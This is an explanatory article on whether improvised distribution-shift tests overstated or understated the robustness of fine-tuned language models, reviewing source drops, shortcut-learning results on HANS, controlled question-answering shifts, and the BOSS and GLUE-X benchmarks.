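# Did Improvised Distribution-Shift Tests Overstate or Understate the Robustness of Language Models?

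## How a shift split measures robustness and how it can mislead

The text people give a language model usually differs from the examples it was trained on. For example, a model trained to classify film reviews may be used on restaurant reviews. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language, call a systematic difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. They consider a model more robust the less its performance drops under that shift.

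Until about 2022, researchers mostly improvised their tests of robustness. They trained a model on one public dataset, tested it on another for the same task, and reported how far the score fell. Some critics said this overstated robustness because the second dataset was often too easy or too similar to the first. Others said it understated robustness because the second dataset often followed different labelling rules or was simply harder. Meanwhile, researchers built two larger test suites to make the practice more rigorous. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added out-of-source test sets to eight tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a suite of five tasks and twenty datasets.

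### Training, testing and three recurring tasks

Most of the models in these studies began as networks such as BERT and RoBERTa, which were pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tuned them by training them further on labelled examples of one task. A prompted model instead gets the task as a written instruction, sometimes with a few worked examples, and no further training.

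Researchers usually test a fine-tuned model on a held-back part of its training dataset. This test data is in-distribution (ID) because it comes from the same source as the training data. Test data from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). A shift split consists of a training dataset and an OOD test dataset. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) created shift splits in two ways. It divided some datasets by metadata, such as Yelp restaurant reviews by cuisine, and paired other datasets that resembled each other.

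In sentiment analysis, a model classifies a text as positive or negative (some versions add "neutral"). For example, "This movie was so unbelievably bad" is negative. SST-2 contains short film reviews by experts, and IMDb contains full-length film reviews by ordinary viewers.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model reads a premise and a hypothesis. The premise "A woman is playing a violin on stage" entails the hypothesis "A woman is making music" and contradicts "The stage is empty". The hypothesis "The woman is famous" is neutral, because the premise neither implies it nor rules it out. The two large training sets are SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MNLI, which covers ten kinds of written and spoken English.

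In extractive question answering, the model marks the part of a passage that answers a question. For example, a model given the passage "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work" and the question "When did the bridge open?" should mark "1932". The standard training set is SQuAD, which takes its passages from Wikipedia.

### The source drop

Robustness is usually measured by subtracting a model's score on the shifted test set from its score on the training source's own test set. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, call this difference the source drop. A model with 90% accuracy on the source test set and 75% on the shifted one has a source drop of 15 points. The source drop is negative when the model does better on the shifted data. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect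 Them*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment and NLI datasets and tested it on twelve shift splits, and this happened in three of them.

Papers report the drop in different units. In the GLUE-X results, the best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.18 on the ID tests and 74.62 on the OOD tests, a fall of 14.56 points. Yang and colleagues list it as 16.33 because they divide the fall by the ID score, and they calculate their headline figure of a 20.05% average decay the same way. That figure can't be compared directly with a source drop in points from another paper, and the mismatch is larger when the starting score is lower, since ten points is 11% of 90 but 20% of 50. Neither unit accounts for guessing. On a task with two equally common labels, random guessing scores about 50, so a model that falls from 90 to 70 has lost half of its advantage over guessing.

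### Three changes that lower the same score

In statistical terms a dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(X,Y), where X is the text and Y the correct label. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

P(X) describes how often each text appears, and P(Y|X) describes which label a given text receives. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, classify shifts by which of these changes. They call it a covariate shift when only the texts change, and a label shift when the same texts receive different labels. Their example of a label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. This differs from what Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, call "label distribution shift", which is a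 change in how common each label is. Hupkes and colleagues also point out that if the same text has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear which answer should count as good generalisation.

The equation has no separate factor for difficulty. Difficulty usually enters through P(X), when the test set has a larger share of texts that give any reader little information to work with. It still needs separate treatment, because errors on texts that any model would get wrong are not failures to transfer what the model learned.

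Suppose a model trained on film reviews scores 90 on film reviews and 75 on each of three other test sets. The first contains restaurant reviews, full of words like "soggy" that the model rarely saw in training, and a model trained on restaurant reviews would score 90 on it. The second contains film reviews, but its annotators labeled lukewarm reviews negative, while the original annotators labeled them positive, so the model loses 15 points for following the rule it was taught. The third contains one-line film reviews so terse and ironic that even a model trained on thousands of them scores only 75. The source drop is 15 in all three cases, but it measures failed transfer only for the restaurant reviews.

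Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, turned a similar separation into arithmetic. Call the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. Let R_P(x) be the model's expected error on input x when labels follow the training rule, and R_Q(x) its expected error when they follow the test rule. It only makes sense to compare the two rules on inputs that occur in both datasets, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S that concentrates on such inputs. The rise in error then breaks into three brackets:

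$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P] = \big(E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big) + \big(E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]\big) + \big(E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The left bracket is large when the test data has more of the examples the model already found hard in training. The middle bracket measures the effect of changing the labelling rule while keeping the inputs fixed. The right bracket is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

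Their example is a model that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. It is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Accuracy may be lower in Maryland because more people there are of the kinds that are hard to predict, because people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, or because Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in the training data. Each cause needs a different fix, from reweighting the old data to collecting new data.

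A model may fail on inputs that were absent from training because they are new or because they are hard, and the right bracket does not separate these causes. Cai and colleagues themselves warn that the division between the left and right brackets can be somewhat arbitrary. Distinguishing novelty from difficulty requires the score of a model trained on the test source itself. Calderon and colleagues use that score to compute a second measure, the target drop.

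Real splits mix all of these factors. When Arora and colleagues trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, accuracy fell by 1.8 points; in the opposite direction it fell by 6.3. The distance between two datasets is the same both ways, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. The gap was larger in NLI. From SNLI to RTE, a small NLI dataset with two labels, accuracy fell by 22.6 points, while from RTE to SNLI it rose by 6.9. A model trained on RTE scored only 75.1 on RTE's own test data, while one trained on SNLI scored 90.1 on SNLI's, which suggests that RTE is harder (or that it has too few training examples). The labels also differ, so Arora and colleagues had to merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class to compare the two datasets. The 22.6-point drop may therefore reflect new texts, a changed label set and harder examples, and we can't tell from the figure alone how much each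 contributed.

A shifted test set can also be easier than one drawn from the training source. Models trained on SST do better on Yelp reviews than on SST. The likely reason, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), is that Yelp reviews are longer and contain more cues.

### How researchers chose their splits

A shift split is ad hoc when researchers pick it for the study at hand, with no stated rule for how different or how hard the test data should be. An ad hoc split can still be chosen carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, explained how they built their splits and why they wanted realistic ones. But they paired each dataset with, roughly, a similar one from a distinct source, and this criterion doesn't specify how similar the two should be. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers and found numerous studies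 that assumed a shift between training and test data without checking for one.

The appendix to the BOSS paper has a table of 25 earlier works and the datasets each one used, covering a range of splits.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | What the test set contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | SST-2 | IMDb | Longer film reviews by ordinary viewers |
| Sentiment | IMDb | SemEval | Tweets |
| NLI | MNLI | SNLI | Sentence pairs based on image captions |
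| NLI | MNLI | HANS | Template-made pairs that share many words, designed to defeat a word-matching shortcut |
| NLI | MNLI | ANLI | Hypotheses that people wrote in order to fool a model |
| Question answering | SQuAD | SQuAD Shifts | New passages, some from Reddit and Amazon, collected by SQuAD's own procedure |
| Question answering | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence added |

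The full list clearly shows habit in the choice of datasets. All seven question-answering studies use SQuAD, six of the nine sentiment studies use both SST and IMDb, and 19 of the 25 works cover a single task. But some studies still chose hard tests. Eight of the twelve NLI studies include HANS or ANLI, which are challenge sets, meaning test sets built or filtered to contain examples that models get wrong. This seems at odds with the complaint Yuan and colleagues make alongside the survey, that earlier shifts were not challenging enough. The counts are only a rough guide, since Yuan and colleagues drew the works from the references of two review papers and did not claim that the sample was representative.

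### The two criticisms, step by step

The case that robustness was overstated comes mainly from Yuan and colleagues. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Researchers chose test datasets by habit or popularity, without checking how far they lay from the training data.
2. Many of the chosen datasets came from sources much like the training source, or were easy enough that a model could do well on them despite the shift.
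3. On such a split the source drop is small, even for a model that would lose far more on the texts it will meet in use.
4. Researchers took the small drop as evidence of robustness to shifts in general.
5. So their tests overstated robustness.

Yuan and colleagues' argument depends largely on the word "many", but their two examples cannot show how common the problem was. They consider SST and IMDb too similar, and the shift from Amazon reviews to IMDb too easy. The argument also depends on which shifts matter. SST-2 to IMDb is a sensible test for a company that wants to sort one website's film reviews with a model trained on another's. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Earlier evaluations covered only one or a few tasks, which they think inflated the accuracy figures.

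The opposing case draws on Calderon and colleagues for its claims about difficulty, and on the problem of contradictory labels described above:

1. The source drop compares scores on two different test sets.
2. If the shifted set follows another labelling rule, the model loses points for answers that were correct under the rule it learned.
3. If the shifted set is harder, even a model trained on that source would score lower.
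4. Many shifted sets had mismatched labels or harder examples, challenge sets above all.
5. Researchers took the whole source drop as failed transfer.
6. So their tests understated robustness.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had already complained about how researchers read such results. If a test set consists of examples that a certain model got wrong, that model is guaranteed a low score, and similar models will probably do badly too, whatever their ability. How much of the reported drops came from labels and difficulty has to be measured separately for each split.

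The two conclusions would contradict each other if both applied to every split, but the survey includes splits as different as SST-2 to IMDb and MNLI to HANS. A later experiment in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of split can matter. OPT 30B, an openly available language model, was fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI and then scored 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI. On PAWS, a challenge set made of sentences with scrambled words, it scored 49.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. A researcher would probably call the model fairly robust after seeing only the MNLI result, but might conclude that it had learned nothing that transfers after seeing only the PAWS result.

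A single split can both overstate and understate how much accuracy a model loses under shift. Suppose a film-review model loses five points on a second set of film reviews, purely because the new annotators treated lukewarm reviews differently, and would lose twenty on the tweets its owner wants to sort. The five-point drop overstates the failure to transfer between the two sets of reviews, which is zero, and understates the drop on tweets by fifteen points.

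## What the single-pair evaluations found

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers tested largely the same models and reached very different conclusions about how robust those models were. BERT lost no accuracy on some distribution-shift splits and most of its accuracy on others. The results differed partly because some researchers changed only the topic or source of the texts, while others also changed who wrote the examples, how they wrote them and what the labels meant.

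### Small losses between similar texts

The most reassuring results came from Hendrycks and colleagues, who tested thirteen models on seven datasets. The simplest models counted words or averaged word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. Others fed word vectors into older kinds of neural network, either LSTMs, which read a text word by word, or ConvNets, which look at short runs of neighbouring words. The newest were pretrained Transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa.

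Several of their splits stayed within one dataset, so the labels, format and collection method did not change. BERT trained on the telephone conversations in MNLI scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. BERT trained on reviews of American restaurants did slightly better on Chinese, Italian and Japanese ones (91.0% to 92.0%) than on American ones (90.8%). On Amazon reviews, its performance held up when the product category changed from men's clothing to women's, but dropped when it changed from baby clothing to music.

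The film-review splits changed more, since SST-2 and IMDb use the same two labels but their reviews differ in length and in who wrote them. The table gives percent accuracy for five of the models. The LSTM and ConvNet here use word2vec, a common set of word vectors.

| Model | Trained and tested on SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDb | Trained and tested on IMDb | IMDb to SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.6 | 73.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
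| LSTM | 87.5 | 78.0 | 89.9 | 63.7 |
| ConvNet | 85.3 | 81.0 | 91.0 | 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |

From IMDb to SST-2, the LSTM lost 26 points and BERT only 4, which fits the paper's main conclusion that pretrained Transformers lose much less than older models. The results from SST-2 to IMDb fit it less well, because BERT lost 4.4 points, the same as the ConvNet. BERT was still more accurate than the ConvNet on both datasets.

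The strongest support for the conclusion came from a different task, rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. Hendrycks and colleagues scored the models by how well their ratings correlated with the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect score. An LSTM trained on image captions fell from 75.7 to 38.3 on video captions, while RoBERTa stayed at about 94. However, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5 when tested on a different set of news sentences after training on news headlines, and the larger version of BERT fell from 88.3 to 63.6 on the same shift. Hendrycks and colleagues judged pretrained Transformers "moderately robust" overall, which seems fair given losses of this size.

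Source drops also varied with the direction of transfer and between studies. In a reading-comprehension dataset that Hendrycks and colleagues divided into CNN and Daily Mail articles, BERT lost 6.6 points going from CNN to the Daily Mail but gained 3.6 in reverse. They suspected that one half was harder. In the same study, RoBERTa lost 2.8 points from SST-2 to IMDb and 3.4 in reverse, whereas Arora, Huang and He measured drops of 1.8 and 6.3.

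### New passages, same question-writing procedure

The best-controlled of the early experiments was in question answering. Crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions based on Wikipedia paragraphs. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated this procedure with the same interface, instructions and time limits. They used passages of similar length from other Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, all submitted by other researchers, on the new questions.

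The new Wikipedia set served as a control. F1 scores on it differed from the original scores by only 1.5 points on average, so repeating the procedure had changed little. (F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares some words with the correct one.) Any larger drop on the other three sets therefore had to come mainly from the change of source.

The average model lost 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. BERT-Large, the larger standard version of BERT, lost about 2, 11.5 and 12 points respectively. BiDAF, an older model without pretraining, lost 21 on Amazon, so pretraining helped here too. But XLNet, a pretrained Transformer that had the top score on SQuAD, lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times. A variant of XLNet with almost the same SQuAD score did not have this large a drop, and Miller and colleagues could not explain the difference by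 how the newspaper's punctuation was encoded.

They also measured how well people did. The graduate students and postdocs on the team practised on 500 SQuAD questions with feedback, then answered about 1,000 from each test set. They scored 0.1 points lower on the New York Times set than on the original SQuAD, 2.9 lower on Reddit and 3.0 lower on Amazon. Even these small drops may overstate the effect of the new sources, because the same people scored 2.7 points lower on the new Wikipedia set. They did only 0.3 points worse on Amazon reviews than on the new Wikipedia passages, while BERT-Large did 10.0 points worse.

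Questions can become harder for a model without becoming harder for people. For example, 19% of a sample of Amazon questions required world knowledge to match the question's wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. To test whether such differences mattered, Miller and colleagues took each model's score on each type of question and recalculated its average using the new mix of types. This is close to Cai and colleagues' left bracket, which measures the effect of having more of the examples on which a model already did poorly. Reweighting by the type of reasoning explained almost none of the drop. Reweighting by the type of answer, or by how much the question and the answer sentence differed in structure, explained only a small part.

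The experiment offers good evidence that SQuAD models failed to transfer to Reddit and Amazon but transferred fairly well to the New York Times. Someone who had built only the New York Times test could have reported that the models were robust.

### From one inference dataset to another

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) were much more pessimistic in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*. They trained six models on SNLI, MNLI or both, and tested each on a dataset it had not been trained on. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average, and they concluded that most models of the time could not generalise well in NLI.

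That average covers quite different kinds of shift. SNLI and MNLI share a crowdsourcing method and nearly identical annotation instructions, so moving between them mostly changes the genre. The third dataset, SICK, takes its sentences from image and video captions, much as SNLI does, but its sentence pairs were generated automatically to test particular points of grammar and logic, rather than written by people. Three of the five splits behind the average used SICK as the test set.

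| Trained on | Tested on | Average drop, six models | BERT's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SNLI | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 26.0 | 14.9 |
| MNLI | SICK | 25.2 | 29.0 |
| SNLI | SICK | 32.8 | 33.5 |
| Both | SICK | 31.8 | 31.5 |

BERT lost about half as much accuracy as the other models between SNLI and MNLI, in line with what Hendrycks and colleagues later found, but it had no such advantage on SICK. A model trained on SNLI's captions did badly on MNLI's wider range of English, while a model trained on MNLI did much better on captions.

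Talman and Chatzikyriakidis noticed that SICK also seemed to define contradiction more narrowly than SNLI, where two captions contradict each other if they describe different situations. In one SICK pair, one sentence describes a child running over fallen leaves and the other describes a child lying on a leaf-covered road. BERT trained on SNLI labeled the pair "contradiction", but the official label was "neutral".

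In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) later trained eight models on SNLI and MNLI together. The models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 90% on MNLI, but only from 55% to 58% on SICK. Since much better models gained almost nothing on SICK, its test data is probably at least partly responsible for the low scores.

### Question answering across datasets

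Question-answering researchers found equally large drops when they moved a model between existing datasets. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) reported that BERT trained on SQuAD scored 86.5 F1 on SQuAD but only 35.6 on TriviaQA. On three other datasets it scored between 55.3 and 77.5. The paper distinguished solving a dataset from solving a task, and concluded that SQuAD models still needed training examples from each new dataset.

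Talmor and Berant (2019) compared ten datasets more systematically in *MultiQA*. They converted the questions to one format, used the same training procedure throughout and took 75,000 training examples from each large dataset. The source of the passages, the style of the questions and the kind of reasoning still varied, and accuracy fell further as more of these changed. For instance, HotpotQA and WikiHop both require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, but people wrote HotpotQA's questions, while WikiHop's are entries from a database. BERT trained on HotpotQA found the exact answer to only 10.2% of WikiHop's questions, compared with 52.9% for BERT trained on WikiHop.

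Talmor and Berant also reported scores for models trained and tested on the same dataset, which many studies left out and which change how some of the drops look. BERT trained on SQuAD found the exact answer to 78.0% of SQuAD's questions and 31.8% of those in NewsQA, whose passages are CNN articles. That is a source drop of 46 points, but BERT trained on NewsQA scored only 46.0% on NewsQA, 14 points more than the SQuAD model. In the opposite direction, the NewsQA model scored higher on SQuAD (60.4%) than on NewsQA.

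Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found something similar with five datasets. The best model for each test set was always the one trained on that dataset, and in that sense they were right that all their models did worse on datasets they weren't trained on. But their model trained on QuAC, a dataset of conversational questions, had an F1 score of 33.3 on QuAC and 39.4 on SQuAD, so its source drop was negative. They had removed the earlier turns of each conversation to make the formats match, which left some of QuAC's questions without the context needed to answer them. They concluded that some test sets were easier than others, and warned that too many easy questions would make a model look more capable than it is.

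The largest of these efforts, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019), went well beyond a single pair, converting 18 question-answering datasets to a common format for a competition. Ten teams trained their systems on six of the datasets, and the organisers tested them on the other twelve, keeping the identity of six secret until the end. The winning system had an average F1 score of 84.1 on the training sources and 72.5 on the new ones. The organisers' own BERT-Large system scored 76.3 and 61.8. The winner's scores on individual new datasets ranged from 53.5 on school reading exams to 89.0 on simple questions made from templates, so conclusions drawn from only one of them would have depended heavily on which was chosen. The ranking of the systems was much more stable, as those that did best on the training sources also did best on the new ones.

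Miller and colleagues objected to this whole line of work because the passages, the annotators, the interface and the way people write questions can all change together between existing datasets, so a drop in a model's score can't be attributed to any one of them. Even people's scores differed by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. These studies therefore couldn't measure how much of the drop was failed transfer, though the objection doesn't show that the models transferred well.

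### HANS and the word-matching shortcut

The most alarming scores came from HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test whether models trained on MNLI were checking for shared words and ignoring grammar. A model could do well on MNLI this way because, in the training data, a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. They counted 2,158 such pairs where it did and 261 where it did not.

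HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of the pairs. It fails, for example, on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" even though it contains every word of that sentence. The templates also cover two narrower versions of the shortcut. One treats any unbroken run of words in the premise as true ("The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced"). The other does the same for any complete phrase or clause ("If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept").

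HANS keeps MNLI's task but has two labels instead of three. It uses only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant constructions. Its examples come from templates rather than human writers, and pairs that were rare in MNLI make up half of the test.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, where guessing would score 50%, it scored between 95% and 99% where the shortcut gave the right answer, and 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups where the shortcut gave the wrong one. The average over the whole set is about 55%, close to the score from guessing, but the separate scores show that BERT almost always answered "entailment".

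Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, scoring 76% on it compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. But the crowdworkers made about as many mistakes on one label as on the other, so they were not using the shortcut. When the researchers added 30,000 similar template sentences to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% in all six groups. BERT could evidently learn the distinction, but training on MNLI had rarely required it to. Part of the improvement came from learning the templates, however. When the added data left out some templates, BERT did well on certain missing ones and scored 0% on others.

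### One hundred runs of the same model

These HANS figures came from a single BERT model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random initial weights of the small classifier on top.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where general word overlap gives the wrong answer, they scored between 5% and 55%, with an average of 28%. The range was even wider, from 0% to 66%, for pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

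Zhou and colleagues traced this kind of instability to examples that resemble one another. Let $c_i$ be 1 if a model answers example $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The variance of its accuracy on $N$ examples, from one training run to the next, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{accuracy}) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(c_i, c_j)\Big)$$

The left sum covers random changes in individual answers, which largely cancel out in a big test set. The right sum is large when many answers change together, as they do when a thousand sentences come from one template. There are 5,000 word-overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. If the answers to these pairs varied independently, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 0.7 points, but it was 12 points.

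According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the training runs that did relatively well on these pairs settled in a different region of low training error from the runs that failed. Small random differences early in training could apparently send the same model towards either region.

This variation matters most when comparing models. With a standard deviation of 12 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17. A researcher who trained two architectures once each could easily have found a 17-point gap on these pairs when there was no real difference. Overall HANS scores vary much less because they include the half that BERT nearly always gets right. In ten runs by Zhou and colleagues, BERT-base's overall score averaged 62.3% with a standard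 deviation of 1.5 points, which was still six times its standard deviation on MNLI.

The main finding about the shortcut is more reliable. On the two narrower versions, even the best of the 100 runs scored only 14% and 24% where the shortcut failed, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some shifted test sets also gave more stable scores. BERT-base's SICK scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so bad luck in training does not explain the poor results there.

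### What a reader in early 2022 could fairly have believed

By early 2022, these studies gave good reason to think that pretraining made fine-tuned models more robust, at least between datasets that resembled each other. Readers could also be fairly confident that a new source of text alone sometimes lowered a model's score by ten points or more, because the SQuAD experiment had kept the question-writing procedure fixed and human scores had barely changed. It was also reasonable to believe that BERT had learned a word-matching shortcut from MNLI, but not to rank models by a single HANS score each.

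The evaluations gave much less support to a general verdict. "Moderately robust" and "unable to generalise" each described the results on the tested splits reasonably well, but nobody had drawn those splits from a defined range of shifts. An average drop of 24.9 points depended as much on the decision to use SICK three times as on the models. The large drops between existing datasets were real losses of accuracy, but their causes were mostly unknown.

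In early 2022, a company planning to use its review classifier on customer emails could have learned from the published results that BERT was a safer choice than an LSTM. To find out how much accuracy the classifier would lose, the company would have had to label some emails and test the model on them.

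## Whether the shifts were too mild and the test sets too easy

Yuan and colleagues argue that some of the test texts earlier researchers used were too similar to the training texts, and that some test sets were too easy. A test set can have one of these problems without the other. For example, a model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles may fail on new questions that people wrote to trick it, even if they are about the same articles. A model trained on product reviews may do very well on film reviews, despite the change of subject, because the film reviewers repeat their opinion for several paragraphs.

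The distinction affects how to interpret a small source drop. If the test texts closely resemble the training texts, the drop is small because little has changed, and researchers can infer almost nothing from it about other shifts. If the test texts differ from the training texts but are easy, the model has transferred something, though perhaps only the ability to recognise obvious cases.

### How BOSS measures resemblance

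Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a network that converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They embedded every text in a dataset and averaged the results. The similarity of datasets A and B is the cosine of the angle between their two averages, multiplied by 100:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=100\cdot\frac{\mu_A\cdot\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert},\qquad \mu_A=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\mathrm{embed}(x)$$

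Averages that point in the same direction score 100, and averages at right angles score 0.

SST and IMDb have a similarity score of 84.62, the third highest among the 21 possible pairs of seven sentiment datasets. This supports the complaint that the shift between them is too mild, and most of the sentiment studies in the BOSS survey used that pair. But SST and Yelp score 19.43, the lowest of the 21, and SST and Amazon score 33.70. Those pairs were popular too. Yang and colleagues, for instance, test their SST-2 models on Yelp and Amazon as well as IMDb. Choosing datasets by popularity therefore produced both very similar and very dissimilar pairs.

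The measure is also fairly crude, because it compares averages, which don't reflect how varied a dataset is. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for talk about films and one for talk about food. A dataset with equal numbers of pure film reviews (1, 0) and pure food reviews (0, 1) has the average (0.5, 0.5). If another dataset contains only reviews of dinner-and-a-film evenings, all at (1, 1), its average points in the same direction, so the similarity between the datasets is 100. But each review in one dataset has a similarity of only about 71 to each review in the other.

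For some tasks, the measure also leaves out part of each example. Yuan and colleagues embedded only the premises in NLI and only the passages in question answering, so a change in how people wrote the hypotheses or questions doesn't affect the score.

### Similar texts were not always easier

To see how hard each sentiment dataset was, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large, a pretrained model with about 740 million parameters, on Amazon product reviews. It scored 90.94% on the Amazon test set. They then tested it on six other datasets.

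| Test set | Texts | Labels | Average length | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | Amazon product reviews | 2 | 130 | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| DynaSent | Sentences selected or written to be hard for models | 3 | 14 | 57.30 | 47.38 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 3 | 132 | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 2 | 229 | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 3 | 19 | 33.70 | 75.16 |
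| SemEval | Tweets | 3 | 20 | 24.74 | 49.90 |

IMDb is quite far from Amazon, but the model did better on it than on Amazon itself. DynaSent is nearer to Amazon, and the model got fewer than half of its examples right. A rank correlation shows how well the order of the similarities matches the order of the scores, with 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. It depends on the difference $d$ between each dataset's two ranks. Calculated from the published tables, the value for these six datasets is

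$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 22}{6\times 35}\approx 0.37$$

Six datasets are too few for a precise estimate, and DynaSent strongly affects this one. Without DynaSent, the correlation rises to 0.90, so resemblance may be a useful guide among sentiment datasets not designed to be difficult. The same calculation for the other four tasks in BOSS gives less reason to rely on resemblance.

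| Task | Trained on | Other datasets tested | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon | 6 | 0.37 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Civil Comments | 7 | −0.32 |
| NLI | MNLI | 7 | 0.04 |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD | 4 | 0.60 |
| Question answering | SQuAD | 7 | −0.29 |

Outside sentiment analysis, the measure still works poorly when the dataset labeled adversarial is left out of each task. The correlation becomes 0.09 for toxic comments, −0.20 for NLI and −0.09 for question answering.

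Question answering has the clearest exceptions. SQuAD Shifts, which Miller and colleagues built by repeating SQuAD's procedure on new passages, is the least similar of the seven to SQuAD (42.83) but also the easiest, with an F1 score of 89.02. AdversarialQA is the most similar (96.29) because it reuses SQuAD's passages, but its questions were written to fool models, and the score drops to 51.19. In both cases, how people wrote the questions seems to have mattered far more than the subject of the passages.

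Two very similar datasets can still differ greatly in difficulty. DynaSent and Yelp have the highest similarity of any sentiment pair, 88.99, but the Amazon model scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp.

### What made some sentiment sets easy

Length predicts the sentiment scores better than resemblance does. The model scored at least 89% on the three datasets of long reviews and at most 75% on the three with short texts. The rank correlation between average length and accuracy is 0.77. This fits the earlier explanation that SST models did better on Yelp because longer reviews contain more cues. But the short datasets differ in other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to length.

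The tests were easy partly because of how Yuan and colleagues prepared the data. They trained the model to choose between positive, negative and neutral, but DSC and IMDb contain no neutral reviews, so the model never had to recognise one there. Those are the only two datasets on which it beat its Amazon score. They also removed many borderline cases from Amazon, Yelp and SST. For Amazon and Yelp, they kept reviews with one, three or five stars and discarded those with two or four. For SST, they similarly dropped the two bands between the middle and the extremes. They did not do this for SemEval or DynaSent, the two datasets with the lowest scores.

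Yuan and colleagues give IMDb as an example of a shift that is too easy. Their Amazon model had little trouble with it, scoring 92.69, but a version of IMDb with neutral reviews might have been much harder. The example is therefore weaker evidence about film reviews in general than it first appears.

### Which splits later models passed

The BOSS scores come from one model per task. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested many more models on the splits that researchers had used. From 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, they kept 13 training datasets that each appeared in at least four papers, which gave 101 splits. They fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to about 13 billion parameters, on each training dataset. The largest had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as the standard version of RoBERTa.

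They called a split questionable if one of the five models with the best source scores lost no more than 3 points on the shifted data. By this rule, 15 of the 62 splits with an out-of-distribution test set (24%) were no longer suitable for studying the robustness of fine-tuned models.

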